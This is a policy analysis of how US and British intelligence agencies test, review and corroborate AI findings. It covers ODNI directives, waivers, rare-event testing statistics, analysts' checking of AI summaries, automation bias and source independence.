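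Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact AI uses. The inventory listed the purpose, expected benefits and risks of each use, and described how the agency managed those risks. The adviser could therefore see where agencies were relying on AI for serious decisions, but could not tell from the inventory whether a particular label on a photograph was right.

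### Waivers

An agency could skip one or more safeguards for a specific application if its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and could not delegate the decision. A waiver lasted no more than a year and could be renewed.

To waive a safeguard, the officer had to explain in writing how following it would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. If a crisis began while the independent evaluation of the launcher model was still weeks from finished, for example, the officer could waive the evaluation because waiting would unacceptably impede critical operations, but keep the requirement to test the model in realistic conditions. Ordinary inconvenience did not justify a waiver, but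 the agency that wanted the model also decided what counted as unacceptable.

The chief AI officer had to tell agency leaders about a waiver immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Waivers had to be reassessed if circumstances changed significantly, and all were reviewed each year. The Director of National Intelligence had to publish an annual count of waivers at the intelligence agencies, from which the public could have learned how often the agencies used them but not why. A chief AI officer could use this procedure to waive the safeguards, but not the framework's prohibitions.

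### Records for all agency AI

ODNI's Directive 505 covers both ordinary and high-impact uses of AI, with a few exceptions. It requires each agency to have a process for approving a system for a given use, including new uses of a system it already has. For example, a model approved to find ships would need a new approval before anyone used it to find launchers.

Agencies must also audit their systems periodically for both performance and compliance, and their staff must be able to verify the results. ODNI lets agencies decide how often to audit. Between audits, agencies must test for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or as often as they judge necessary. If a planned change to a system could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the agency planning it must give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice.

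The directive also provides for a central registry of models. The community's chief AI officer designates the registry and decides what each entry contains, and agencies must then register every model they have. Staff in other agencies can search the entries, except those exempted by secrecy rules. An analyst who receives reports of the same launcher from two agencies could check the registry to see whether both relied on the same model.

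Agencies must maintain traceability between a model's inputs and outputs as far as practicable, meaning that they can follow a result back to the material that produced it. This is fairly easy with an image model, because each label belongs to a photograph. With a language model, it depends on where the answer came from. If software searches a store of reports and passes the relevant ones to the model, the agency can record which reports it passed. An answer that comes from training may not be traceable to any document. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that shape its responses, and leaves no stored copy of the documents, as Feldman explains in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026).

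Congress has its own recordkeeping and review requirements, which do not depend on the 2024 memorandum. Under the U.S. Code section that supports ODNI's ethics guidance, the director's policies must set minimum documentation for AI that agencies buy, consistent where necessary with the rules for AI they build. The policies must also include guidelines for tracking how retraining or retiring a model affects connected systems. The director must review the policies at least once a year, according to PolicyRisk.

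The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), which is only guidance, has the most detailed questions about the tests. Before deploying a system, a team should choose how to measure its performance and decide what level is needed. Suggested measures include precision and recall. For the launcher model, precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers, and recall is the share of real launchers that the model flags. A team searching for a hidden force might accept many false alarms if the model missed few launchers, but a team choosing targets could not.

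The framework includes questions about whether an auditor or a user of the output could tell which version of a model was running at a given time and what data it drew on. Other questions cover how the team tested the system, what the system is not for, and what a supplier might withhold as a trade secret. Teams should also be prepared to answer an intelligence reader who asks, "How do you know this?"

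C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that when a journalist asked how ODNI would verify that agencies followed the framework, an official named Huebner pointed to this documentation. Lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could consult it. This is a real but slow check, and the inspectors would depend largely on records written by the teams they were inspecting.

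### The interim guidance on foundation models

A foundation model, such as a large language model, is an AI system that learns from broad data and can serve many purposes. Its training data often includes information about Americans, which intelligence agencies may handle only under guidelines that the attorney general approves. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, which ODNI released in November 2024, addresses this problem.

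According to the guidance, acquiring a model does not generally count as "collecting" the data used to train it, but it could if the agency had the ability, authority and intent to extract that data. Before acquiring a model, an agency should examine how it intends to use the model and, where practicable, what data the model was trained on.

The agency faces stricter rules if it then trains the model further on information covered by the attorney general's guidelines, or connects the model to a database of such information. It must follow those guidelines, including any limits on searching, keeping and sharing the information. An answer to a prompt can count as collection too, if someone saves or uses it and it contains information the agency does not already hold. Agencies should look for ways to trace information about Americans in their products back to the model that supplied it.

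The guidance protects privacy and does little to show whether a model is accurate, but it can affect which models an agency has to test. Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that the rules on further training make no sense for a model, because nobody can search its weights for a record and delete it. He expects cautious agencies to stop adapting models themselves and instead buy commercial systems they can't inspect.

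Feldman's prediction is plausible, and the 2026 memorandum also pushes agencies that way by favoring commercial systems. But he is inferring how agencies will read the rules, and the burden should be lighter for foreign missile imagery, which contains little about Americans. The lawyers had reason for caution too, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Feldman accepts this but argues that technical measures, such as filtering a model's output, can increasingly manage the risk.

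The lawyers promised to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. The guidance cites the 2024 framework, which is no longer in effect, but the attorney general's guidelines still apply.

### Central accreditation and local assurance

American agencies approve their own systems. For Britain, Hughes and colleagues propose splitting approval between a central programme and the organisations that use the models. The programme would accredit AI systems that met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and came with a record of their biases. Each organisation would then decide whether an accredited system suited a particular problem, using a method that the programme had also accredited. In 2024, according to their study, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no accreditation process, although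 the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI.

The launcher model shows why testing at one level might not be enough. Central testers could check whether the model resists tampering and has complete documentation, but they could not establish that it works on one country's forested bases in winter. A local team with imagery experts could do that, but it might lack security specialists and would be judging a tool its own colleagues had asked for.

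Accreditation would also take time and dedicated staff. Suppliers release new versions every few months, and tests of an older version are weak evidence about the current one. A minister might take central accreditation as proof that a model is right about the question at hand. Several of the 16 officials in the British exercise supported the idea, and one wanted "authoritative statements on the potential strengths and limitations of particular models". Their support is good evidence of what would reassure the readers of assessments, but the exercise did not measure whether accredited models make fewer mistakes.

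### The test methods ordered in 2026

In the 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026. The methods were to go to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, and the memorandum provided for publication only "where appropriate". No published version was known by early December, but finished methods may exist in classified form. The White House also wanted plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if there was money for it.

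The Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the memorandum describes the change as bringing testing in-house. Under President Biden, a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, handled voluntary testing of the most advanced models. In-house testing suits intelligence analysis in one respect, because a realistic test of the launcher model needs classified images. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

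The testing work that the government has announced since June concerns security. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability. The White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a leading role in the programme. Hacking ability does not indicate whether a model can tell a launcher from a crane. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies also published advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents, which is a different subject from testing.

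Staffing may limit what any standard method can achieve. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and the Government Accountability Office (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon's office overseeing responsible AI faced workforce problems.

### Testing for rare events

All these rules assume that an agency can find enough examples to test a model on. It can for launchers, since armies own many and parade them. But there might be only a handful of confirmed cases to test a model that looks for signs of a covert nuclear or missile programme.

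A perfect score on so few cases is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If a model has a true detection rate of *p* and the cases are independent, it will find all *n* with probability *pⁿ*. A model that detects 55 per cent of covert programmes would find five out of five about one time in twenty. The table shows the lowest detection rate consistent with a perfect score, using the common 5 per cent cut-off.

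| Confirmed cases, all found | Lowest detection rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55 per cent |
| 10 | 74 per cent |
| 20 | 86 per cent |
| 59 | 95 per cent |

Real cases are weaker evidence than the table implies. Several sites may belong to one programme and share the same design, so they are not independent. The confirmed cases are also the ones that somebody discovered, so a model that does well on them may still miss a state that hides its work better. Testers also cannot be sure of their negative examples, because a factory they count as innocent may contain an undiscovered programme.

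Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. If 10 of 10,000 industrial sites hide a weapons programme, a model that correctly classifies 99 per cent of the sites in each group will flag about 10 weapons sites and 100 others. Only about one alarm in eleven is correct. An agency could truthfully report this model as "99 per cent accurate", but the figure would badly mislead an analyst who had one flagged site to judge.

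Testers can invent cases, for example by generating images of imaginary hidden plants. This gives them more cases, but a good result may show only that the model recognises what its testers think a hidden plant looks like. Testers can also replay old cases using only the evidence available at the time. This works poorly with a language model trained on histories of those cases, because the histories reveal which states had programmes.

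A sounder approach is to test the model on the parts of the task that have many examples. The agency can check how well it labels cooling towers, security fences and specialised trucks in thousands of photographs, and leave analysts to decide what a particular combination of them means. The agency would then have good evidence for the model's labels but none for any conclusion it offered about a secret programme, so it could approve the model for labelling only. Hughes and colleagues found that officials worried about this kind of model, which is so specialised that it has no record of dependable results. An agency could start such a record by logging each of the model's judgments before the answer is known, although the truth about a covert programme may not be known for decades.

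## Human review of machine findings

When an agency has too few cases to test a model properly, as with covert weapons programmes, the analyst who reads the model's output may be the last safeguard before a minister or president relies on it. American rules make that analyst responsible for the resulting judgment, but they are much vaguer about whether the analyst has to check the output and what to check it against.

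### What the American texts ask of the analyst

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, dated July 2020, includes a general commitment to human judgment. Under the principle of human-centred use, agencies promise to temper "technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. Those rights are rarely at issue in an assessment of a foreign missile base, so mostly just the general promise applies to analysts of foreign weapons. Another principle commits agencies to working out who is responsible for AI and its results, but neither principle includes specific instructions for analysts.

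The companion framework is more concrete. Its first question on human judgment is about the points, "if any", at which a decision needs a person, so a team could reasonably answer that a low-risk tool has none. The framework suggests two possible times for review: before analysts use a result, or before it is passed on for other uses. If a model labels missile launchers in satellite photographs, for example, an agency could have someone check every label as it enters a database, which stops errors before they spread. Or it could check only the labels that an assessment relies on, which takes far less work and means the person checking knows what question the label will help answer.

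Other questions cover whether the accountable person knows about the role, what qualifies someone for it, how responsibility passes to a successor, what the person needs to know about the model to judge its reliability, and who steps in when people disagree about an output. The U.S. Intelligence Community also wanted teams to consider how adding an accountable person might introduce new bias. For example, an analyst who has predicted for a year that the launchers would move north may approve a doubtful label because it fits the prediction.

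The 2024 governance framework set requirements for human oversight of AI, mostly for high-impact uses. Agencies had to specify who was accountable for decisions and actions based on AI, provide appropriate human oversight, and have procedures for referring difficult cases to senior leaders. They had to train operators on the particular system and its likely failures, and assess whether they had learned the material. They also had to develop ways to reduce overreliance on AI. The White House gave the example of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

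These duties were poorly suited to finished analysis. The escalation procedures covered risky decisions and risky uses of AI, such as a use that might harm American foreign policy. An analyst who thought a model had misread a photograph would have found no instructions on whom to tell or who would decide. The White House also required periodic human reviews of each system's risks and benefits, but not of its individual findings.

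Two of the framework's prohibitions were stricter about human involvement. Agencies could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The nuclear rule could have covered some intelligence, since a warning that a foreign state is fuelling its missiles may inform such a decision. But a person can be in the loop while only passing the warning along. All these provisions lapsed with the rest of the framework on 5 June 2026.

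Directive 505, which is probably still in force, addresses the duties of staff most directly. Intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with and use it only in that way. They also "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate.

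The words "shall be able to" give analysts a power and place the duty on the agency. The agency would break the rule if its tool fed labels straight into an assessment with no way to remove one, and arguably also if a manager forbade analysts to overrule the model. But an analyst who accepts every label without looking at a photograph does not breach this clause, because the analyst was able to review them. That analyst could only be breaching another rule, such as Directive 203's requirement to describe the quality of the sources and methods behind a judgment.

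ODNI also requires each agency to have a process for responding to inaccurate outputs and identifying who is accountable for them. Users must know how to give feedback on a system, and the agency must address performance outside the expected range. These requirements help when a model repeatedly mistakes cranes for launchers, but they do much less for an analyst with one doubtful label and an assessment due that day.

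### Accountability and verification

Accountability determines who must explain and correct an error. Verification means comparing a finding with the evidence behind it. An agency can have accountability without verification if, for example, a branch chief signs an assessment based on a photograph that nobody has opened.

| Text | Who answers for an error | Who checks a finding, and against what |
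|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles | Agencies develop mechanisms to identify those responsible | Nothing beyond a general promise of human judgment |
| 2020 framework | A designated person, who should know about the role | Teams consider how someone independently verified the results |
| 2024 governance framework (ended June 2026) | Agencies set up ways to hold developers, operators and users accountable | Appropriate human oversight of high-impact uses, with no set method |
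| Directive 505 | The staff who use AI in their analysis | Staff must be able to review findings, with no set method or minimum |
| 2026 memorandum | Commanders, directors and agency heads | No rule for individual findings |
| British Turing study (advice only) | The organisation that produces the assessment | That organisation evaluates accuracy and error rates, and analysts allow for the limitations |

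The American texts are firmer about accountability than about verification, for a practical reason. A model that ranks 10,000 intercepts is useful because nobody has time to read them all, so requiring someone to check every ranking would make it pointless. A narrower, workable rule would require someone to open the original evidence for any AI-derived finding that supports a key judgment. Directive 505 leaves agencies free to adopt such a rule, and some may have done so in classified instructions.

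The lack of a standard for checking machine findings also makes accountability less fair. Suppose a model labels a decoy as a launcher and the assessment is wrong. An investigator can establish that the analyst was responsible for the judgment, but it is hard to say whether the analyst was careless or unlucky. Under Directive 505, an analyst who studied the photograph for an hour and was fooled by a good decoy is in much the same position as one who never looked.

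### Checking one summary

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a foreign army has moved missiles to a northern base. A language model summarizes 40 reports in one page. According to the summary, the army moved 12 launchers to the base in March, and the model cites three reports for this.

The analyst opens the three cited sources. In the first, an agent saw "about a dozen long vehicles under canvas" at the base. In the second, a friendly foreign service expected launchers to move there in the spring. The third is a newspaper article about new barracks, which has nothing to do with the claim. The model described the covered vehicles as launchers and the expected move as something that had already happened. The analyst can defend saying only that an agent saw about 12 covered vehicles and that a partner service expected launchers to arrive.

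The table sets out a full review procedure for an American analyst. No agency has published this procedure, which combines binding rules with steps that follow from the advisory texts or from how these errors arise.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Confirm that this is an appropriate use of the tool | Required by Directive 505 |
| Note a provisional view before reading the summary | Good practice |
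| Open the cited reports and compare each important claim with them | Good practice under Directive 505, and hard to avoid under Directive 203's standard on sources |
| Look for relevant material that the summary left out | Good practice |
| Separate what sources reported from what the model or the analyst inferred | Required in the product by Directive 203 |
| Accept, correct or reject each claim | Directive 505 requires agencies to make this possible |
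| Report a serious error to the people who run the tool | Good practice, and agencies must tell users how to give feedback |
| Record any disagreement and the reason for the decision | Good practice |
| Answer for the final judgment | Required by Directive 505 |

Analysts can guard against anchoring by writing down a provisional view before reading the machine's summary. An analyst who has already noted "probably an exercise, low confidence" can see whether the summary supplied evidence for a change of mind or only a more confident tone. This takes a couple of minutes for someone who knows the subject, but it works badly for a newcomer, who has no view to write down.

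An analyst who opens only the cited reports will not see what the summary omitted. In this example the model left 37 reports uncited. If one of them withdraws the agent's account, an analyst who reads ten at random has a 27 per cent chance of finding it. If three of them cast doubt on the account, the chance of finding at least one is 62 per cent. It makes more sense to skim all 37. If there were thousands of uncited reports, the analyst could search them for words such as "unconfirmed" or "retracted", and for any mention of the launchers being elsewhere.

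A record of a disagreement should include the model's original sentence, the model's version, the reports the analyst opened, the new wording and the reason for the change. If two analysts read the evidence differently, the record should give both readings and name the person who decided between them. The 2020 framework includes a question about whom to involve in such disputes, but Directive 505 does not require analysts to record them.

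*After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article in the American national security publication The Cipher Brief, argues for a fuller record of analysts' reasoning. Analysts weigh sources and consider rival explanations, but the finished document rarely includes this work. AI tools could help them log each step as it happens, and others could then search and audit the log. A colleague reading the missile summary six months later could see that the "12 launchers" were first described as covered vehicles.

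Keeping a review log can also become a formality, because an analyst can easily tick a box marked "sources checked" without checking them. Another opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, warns that American analytic standards could turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". A record of changed wording is better evidence of review, since it is hard to produce without reading the reports, but it shows little when the analyst found nothing to change.

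### How well people catch machine errors

The value of review depends on how many of a model's errors the reviewer catches and how many correct findings the reviewer wrongly rejects. A more accurate model does not necessarily mean fewer errors in the finished product, because analysts who trust it may catch a smaller share of its errors. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 10 claims in 100 wrong and a wary analyst catches 8 of them, leaving 2. A newer model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, but the analyst has come to trust it and catches only a fifth of its errors. The newer model makes one-fifth as many errors, yet the number left in the product falls only from 2 to an average of 1.6 per 100 claims. An agency would need real figures to know how much protection review provides.

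Public research offers little evidence on how well analysts review machine findings. Dreslin and Baweja (2025) concluded in *Yes, No, Maybe So* that it was still unclear how analysts deal with the uncertainty that foundation models express, or how it affects their trust in the models. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and the Department of Energy's office for nuclear nonproliferation research supported the work. None of the experiments they review measured how often intelligence analysts caught a model's mistakes.

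Their own report describes the design of a study that, as of July 2025, had "not yet been conducted" and was awaiting approval from an ethics board. The researchers planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they handle uncertainty in their work, then show them sample outputs that express uncertainty in different ways, ask for their reactions, and look for common themes in the answers.

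Once complete, a study like this would show what analysts prefer and what they think would affect their trust, but it could not show whether review works, because people may not act as they predict. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2024 experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju in which a task's difficulty affected people's reliance on AI more than their stated trust in it. As a later step, Dreslin and Baweja suggest a controlled experiment, which would measure reliance and accuracy directly.

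Three studies from 2025 in their review are related to the subject but do not answer the question. Dhami, Witt and De Werd compared words with pictures as ways of expressing probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the words, but interpreted every format inconsistently. The experiment did not test whether analysts catch AI errors, but it gives a reason for caution about any tool that relies on a displayed probability to signal when an analyst should look harder.

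In the second study, by Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel, a continuous display of uncertainty increased trust among 58 per cent of the participants who had started with a negative view of AI. This is an improvement only if the system deserved more trust. The third, by Chang, Silalahi and Lee, covered 566 users of ChatGPT. Asking follow-up questions reduced their uncertainty more than passively observing the system, and consulting other people reduced it most. But users can feel less uncertain and still be wrong, because a fluent model can give a reassuring answer to a follow-up question about a claim it got wrong the first time.

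In older experiments, Salimzadeh and colleagues found that people relied on AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain than when they were simpler. Intelligence questions are usually complex and uncertain, so this result is worrying if it holds for trained analysts. Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2023 that novices slowed down and thought more analytically when a system communicated its uncertainty well, which reduced overreliance.

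The most useful approach for an intelligence agency may be one that comes from medicine. In 2020, Schaekermann and colleagues tested an assistant that highlighted the cases experts were likely to disagree on and gave arguments for each classification. Experts using it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, and how accurately they corrected the labels depended partly on how relevant the arguments were. A model that identifies launchers could similarly direct an analyst to the 30 photographs that imagery experts would dispute and give the arguments for "launcher" and "crane" in each. But experts may all mistake a good decoy for a launcher, leaving no disagreement for the model to flag.

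People can also discard correct information. Dreslin and Baweja open with the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Officers reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship to attack, although its transponder identified it as a commercial flight. The crew misinterpreted conflicting data under pressure; they were not deferring to AI. A reviewer with the power to reject a machine's finding can make the same mistake, so a test of human review has to count the correct findings that reviewers reject as well as the errors they miss.

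Agencies could run such a test themselves. They could plant known kinds of errors in old summaries, mix these with sound summaries, and give them all to analysts working to normal deadlines. The test would need many planted errors. If analysts caught 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI, but does not require them to measure how well people review its output.

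### Delegation and the protection of judgment

Recent essays in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* differ on how much analysts should hand over to machines. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate, and the case for handing over more can start from that description.

Analysts have long delegated some judgments to others. An analyst who quotes a translated intercept relies on a linguist instead of learning the language to check the translation, and few people would call this abandoning judgment. Sensible delegation depends on the delegate's record, on knowing what the delegate does badly, and on being able to take the work back. On those terms, a model that labels vehicles more accurately than a tired human could reasonably be given the job. Insisting that a person do the work also carries a risk,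 because the reports nobody has time to read may contain an important warning.

Schlickenmaier adds that accelerating technological change is increasing the pressure on intelligence services to change radically to meet their customers' demands. He proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence", along with investments and policy changes to bring them about. His warning that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete deserves to be taken seriously, because a minister who finds official assessments too slow can ask a commercial chatbot instead, and no analyst will review its answer. An agency that refuses to speed up in order to protect human review could therefore reduce the amount of reviewed analysis that reaches decision-makers.

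Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, makes the case for caution in *Judgment Under Tempo*, arguing that digital platforms reward speed and clear presentation, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if a platform shows a neat summary for each of 50 missile bases, an analyst who leaves one blank because the evidence is too thin looks slower than a colleague who fills it in, even though the blank may be the better judgment.

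Edmondson also argues that these pressures rarely produce an immediate error, and this is where the two positions conflict. Someone who wants to delegate more can propose judging the model by its record and giving it whatever tasks it does better than analysts. But if analysts are slowly losing the ability to notice when a question is beyond the model's abilities, the record may look excellent for years, because most of the questions in it are routine and the loss would show up in rare, unexpected cases.

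The claim that AI use causes harm that stays hidden for years is hard to disprove, and people could say the same of almost any new tool. Agencies could test the claim by looking for earlier signs. They could measure how often analysts write that the evidence does not support a conclusion, how often they record dissent, and how much time they spend reading the original reports. If those numbers held steady as AI use grew, the case for worry would be considerably weaker.

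Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a related argument about military commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, prized a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that this ability comes from practice and experience, and that automation bias erodes it because it "substitutes deference for judgement". They also fear that when everyone uses the same models, people lose the variety of views that helps someone notice what the models have missed.

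The essay is about command rather than analysis, and it argues from theory, without measuring any loss of skill. But it corrects the easy assumption that good judgment must be slow, because the ability Clausewitz admired is fast. On this view, the practice behind a judgment needs protecting, and an analyst who has never worked through raw reports would not gain that practice by slowing down.

The case for delegating work to a model is strongest for tasks such as labelling vehicles, where an agency can measure the errors. It is weaker for judgments about a state's motives, because an agency can't establish how accurate a model is if it never learns the right answers. The same is true of human analysts, but they can at least state their assumptions and answer questions about them.

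Edmondson's remedy is for analysts to explicitly choose a "posture", which could fit either kind of work. An editor might decide at the outset whether a question needs a synthesis by noon or a two-week examination, and write the decision down. An analyst given two weeks would then have permission to leave a box empty.

### Training the reviewers

The 2024 governance framework had the broadest training rule. It required agencies to prepare training for supervisors and people who use AI outputs, as well as for developers and operators. This mattered for finished analysis because a branch chief who has never seen the model fail is poorly prepared to question a draft that depends on it.

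With the framework gone, the main public requirement is in Directive 505, under which agency heads must ensure that their staff have the basic AI skills and knowledge their roles require, and more advanced skills where appropriate. The intelligence community's chief AI officer and its human capital officer define or identify those skills. The directive does not specify how many hours the training should take, whether staff must pass a test, or whether they practise on real errors. The 2020 framework's suggestion to explain that machine errors may differ from human ones would make a good first lesson. For example, a tired person summarising 40 reports tends to skim the last ten, while a model may process all 40 and then attach a true statement to the wrong report.

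British advice focuses more on what reviewers must understand. Hughes and colleagues propose training for analysts and decision-makers, and say the organisation that produces an assessment should be responsible for evaluating technical measures such as accuracy and error rates. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that all-source analysts urgently need training in AI literacy.

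Analysts need critical thinking to work out what the technical measures mean for the question at hand. An analyst who hears that the launcher model is right 95 per cent of the time should ask which photographs the testers used, how many real launchers were among them, and whether the army has bought new vehicles since. Asking these questions doesn't require the ability to build a model. They resemble the questions an analyst would ask about a human agent: how the agent knows, how often they have been right before, and whether anything has changed.

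AI literacy cannot replace knowledge of the subject. An analyst who has taken a course on language models might know that their summaries exaggerate, but not that the army in question also moves bridging equipment on long vehicles under canvas. Analysts have usually learned such things by reading raw reports and summarising them, which is the work that agencies now most want to give to AI. New analysts could summarise some sets of reports themselves before seeing the model's version, then go through the differences with an experienced colleague. This would use up some of the time that the model saves, but it would give them practice with both the subject and the model's mistakes.

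## Corroboration from other sources

A reviewer can study a photograph for an hour, agree with the model that it shows a missile launcher, and still be wrong because the army parked a decoy there. More time with the same photograph won't help, so the analyst needs evidence from another source, such as an intercepted order to the launcher's crew.

### What the American texts require

None of the main American texts on AI requires corroborating evidence. ODNI's Directive 505 makes staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and lets them reject the AI's findings, but it has no clause on a second source. An agency could follow the directive and still publish a judgment based only on one model's label.

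The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2020 framework comes a little closer to addressing corroboration. It includes the question "How were the results independently verified?", but a team could answer by describing how it tested the model before deployment, and those tests would provide little evidence of whether a particular vehicle is a launcher.

The 2024 governance framework required independent evaluation of high-impact systems where practicable, but not of each finding. The White House also banned analysis based solely on AI outputs unless readers received sufficient warning. This gave agencies a mild reason to add a human source, since the analysis would then no longer rest solely on AI, but the source's account did not have to support the model's finding. The ban lapsed in June 2026, and the memorandum that replaced it does not mention corroboration.

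The duty to corroborate therefore rests on general tradecraft standards. Under Directive 203, ODNI expects analysis to be "informed by all relevant information available". Analysts must consider contrary information, and their products should acknowledge significant evidence on both sides. Where important information is missing, analytic offices should identify the gap and work with collectors to fill it. An analyst who has only a model's label must look for more evidence. Analysts who find none may still publish, provided they make clear in the product how thin the evidence is.

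Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, comes closest to a corroboration clause. It recommends a source summary statement, which briefly assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the evidence behind a product. The statement should identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments and those that are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst can comply by writing that nothing corroborates the main source. ODNI "strongly encouraged" these statements but did not require them, and the directive applies only to product types that agencies have designated.

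A strict two-source rule would probably make analysis worse, though it would be easier to enforce. One intercepted order from a general can deserve more weight than three rumours, and analysts under pressure to find a second source might settle for one that repeats the first. A narrower rule would fit the existing directives better. It would require analysts to name an independent source for any AI-derived finding behind a key judgment, or to state that there is none.

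*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposed a different addition to Directive 203. McMahon, a senior American government analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, wanted analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would make it harder to pass on a model's conclusion unexamined. But it would not require a second source, so an analyst who reasoned independently and well from a single photograph could still be fooled by a decoy.

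### What British officials asked for

In Britain, the best evidence on corroboration comes from research. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues reviewed the literature and consulted a few experts from universities and industry, besides their interviews and focus groups with 30 officials. They used the exercise with 16 senior officials, set in a fictional election-security crisis, to learn how much technical detail officials needed before trusting a model's outputs in a high-stakes decision, and what raised their confidence.

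The officials questioned the AI findings much harder than they usually question other intelligence. A minority asked where the system had been used before, how testers had evaluated it and how its developers had trained it. All the officials were uneasy about relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and asked for corroboration they could follow. They suggested that public, non-public and secret reporting could all help. One official could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert.

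It makes sense to trust AI more to identify events than causes, because events are easier to corroborate. If a model detects that launchers have left a base, a satellite pass or an agent at the gate can confirm it. If the model infers that they left because the government fears an attack, only someone who knows the government's thinking can confirm it, and few agencies have such a source.

The study also covered "black box" systems, whose methods people cannot interpret. Participants expected analysts to support these systems' outputs with reporting that people can interpret before using the outputs in high-stakes decisions.

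The exercise has several limits beyond its size and the officials' awareness that researchers were watching. Officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, which excluded others from parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing "so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to decide. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore reflect the views of the most confident speakers. Hughes and colleagues also describe no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise cannot show how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI. Some may have been due to the invented crisis.

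The researchers also left out some topics that matter for weapons intelligence, including battlefield decisions, tampering with AI systems, and AI-enriched intelligence from allies. An ally's report that launchers have moved might come from a model, perhaps one trained on the same images as a British one.

The exercise is good evidence that these officials wanted corroboration, but they asked mainly for evidence they could understand, which may not be independent of the model's finding. For example, a clear report that repeats the finding is easy to understand but adds no new evidence. A seismic sensor reading may mean little to a minister but could strongly support a claim that a state has tested a weapon.

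### When a source is independent

An analyst can judge whether another source is independent by asking how likely it is to repeat the model's mistakes. Two models trained on the same photographs often make the same mistakes. If those photographs included no inflatable decoys, both models may label a decoy as a launcher. Buying the models from different suppliers helps only if the suppliers used different training data or methods. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing outputs across several models and adding human review. This can catch an error that only one model makes, but not a gap that all the models share.

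An AI summary of a report doesn't corroborate it, because both have the same origin, but the summary can look like a second source. Directive 206 defines a source broadly enough to include a document, a data record or a database, so an analyst could cite both an agent's report and a database entry that a model extracted from it. ODNI reduces this risk by advising analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence may depend partly on how much source material there is, so counting one report twice could raise that confidence from low to moderate.

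Summaries can also make reports appear to agree by removing detail. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team whose subject drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A model should report those facts, not just that the subject drove "evasively". If a second team saw the subject circle a car park twice, and the model described that as evasive too, the two reports would seem to corroborate a claim that neither team had made. The same could happen if a model summarised both a covered lorry and a fuel delivery as "missile activity".

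McMahon also points out that analysts may not know when AI produced a finding they are relying on. Two agencies might each report a launcher at the same base after running the same model on the same image. This may become more likely, because the White House ordered work to begin by 3 October 2026 on joint exchanges of AI data and models for tasks that national security agencies share. Sharing a good model saves money and may improve accuracy, but agreement between agencies that use it is weaker corroboration. The traceability that Directive 505 requires would help an analyst discover the overlap, if agencies pass on the records with the finding.

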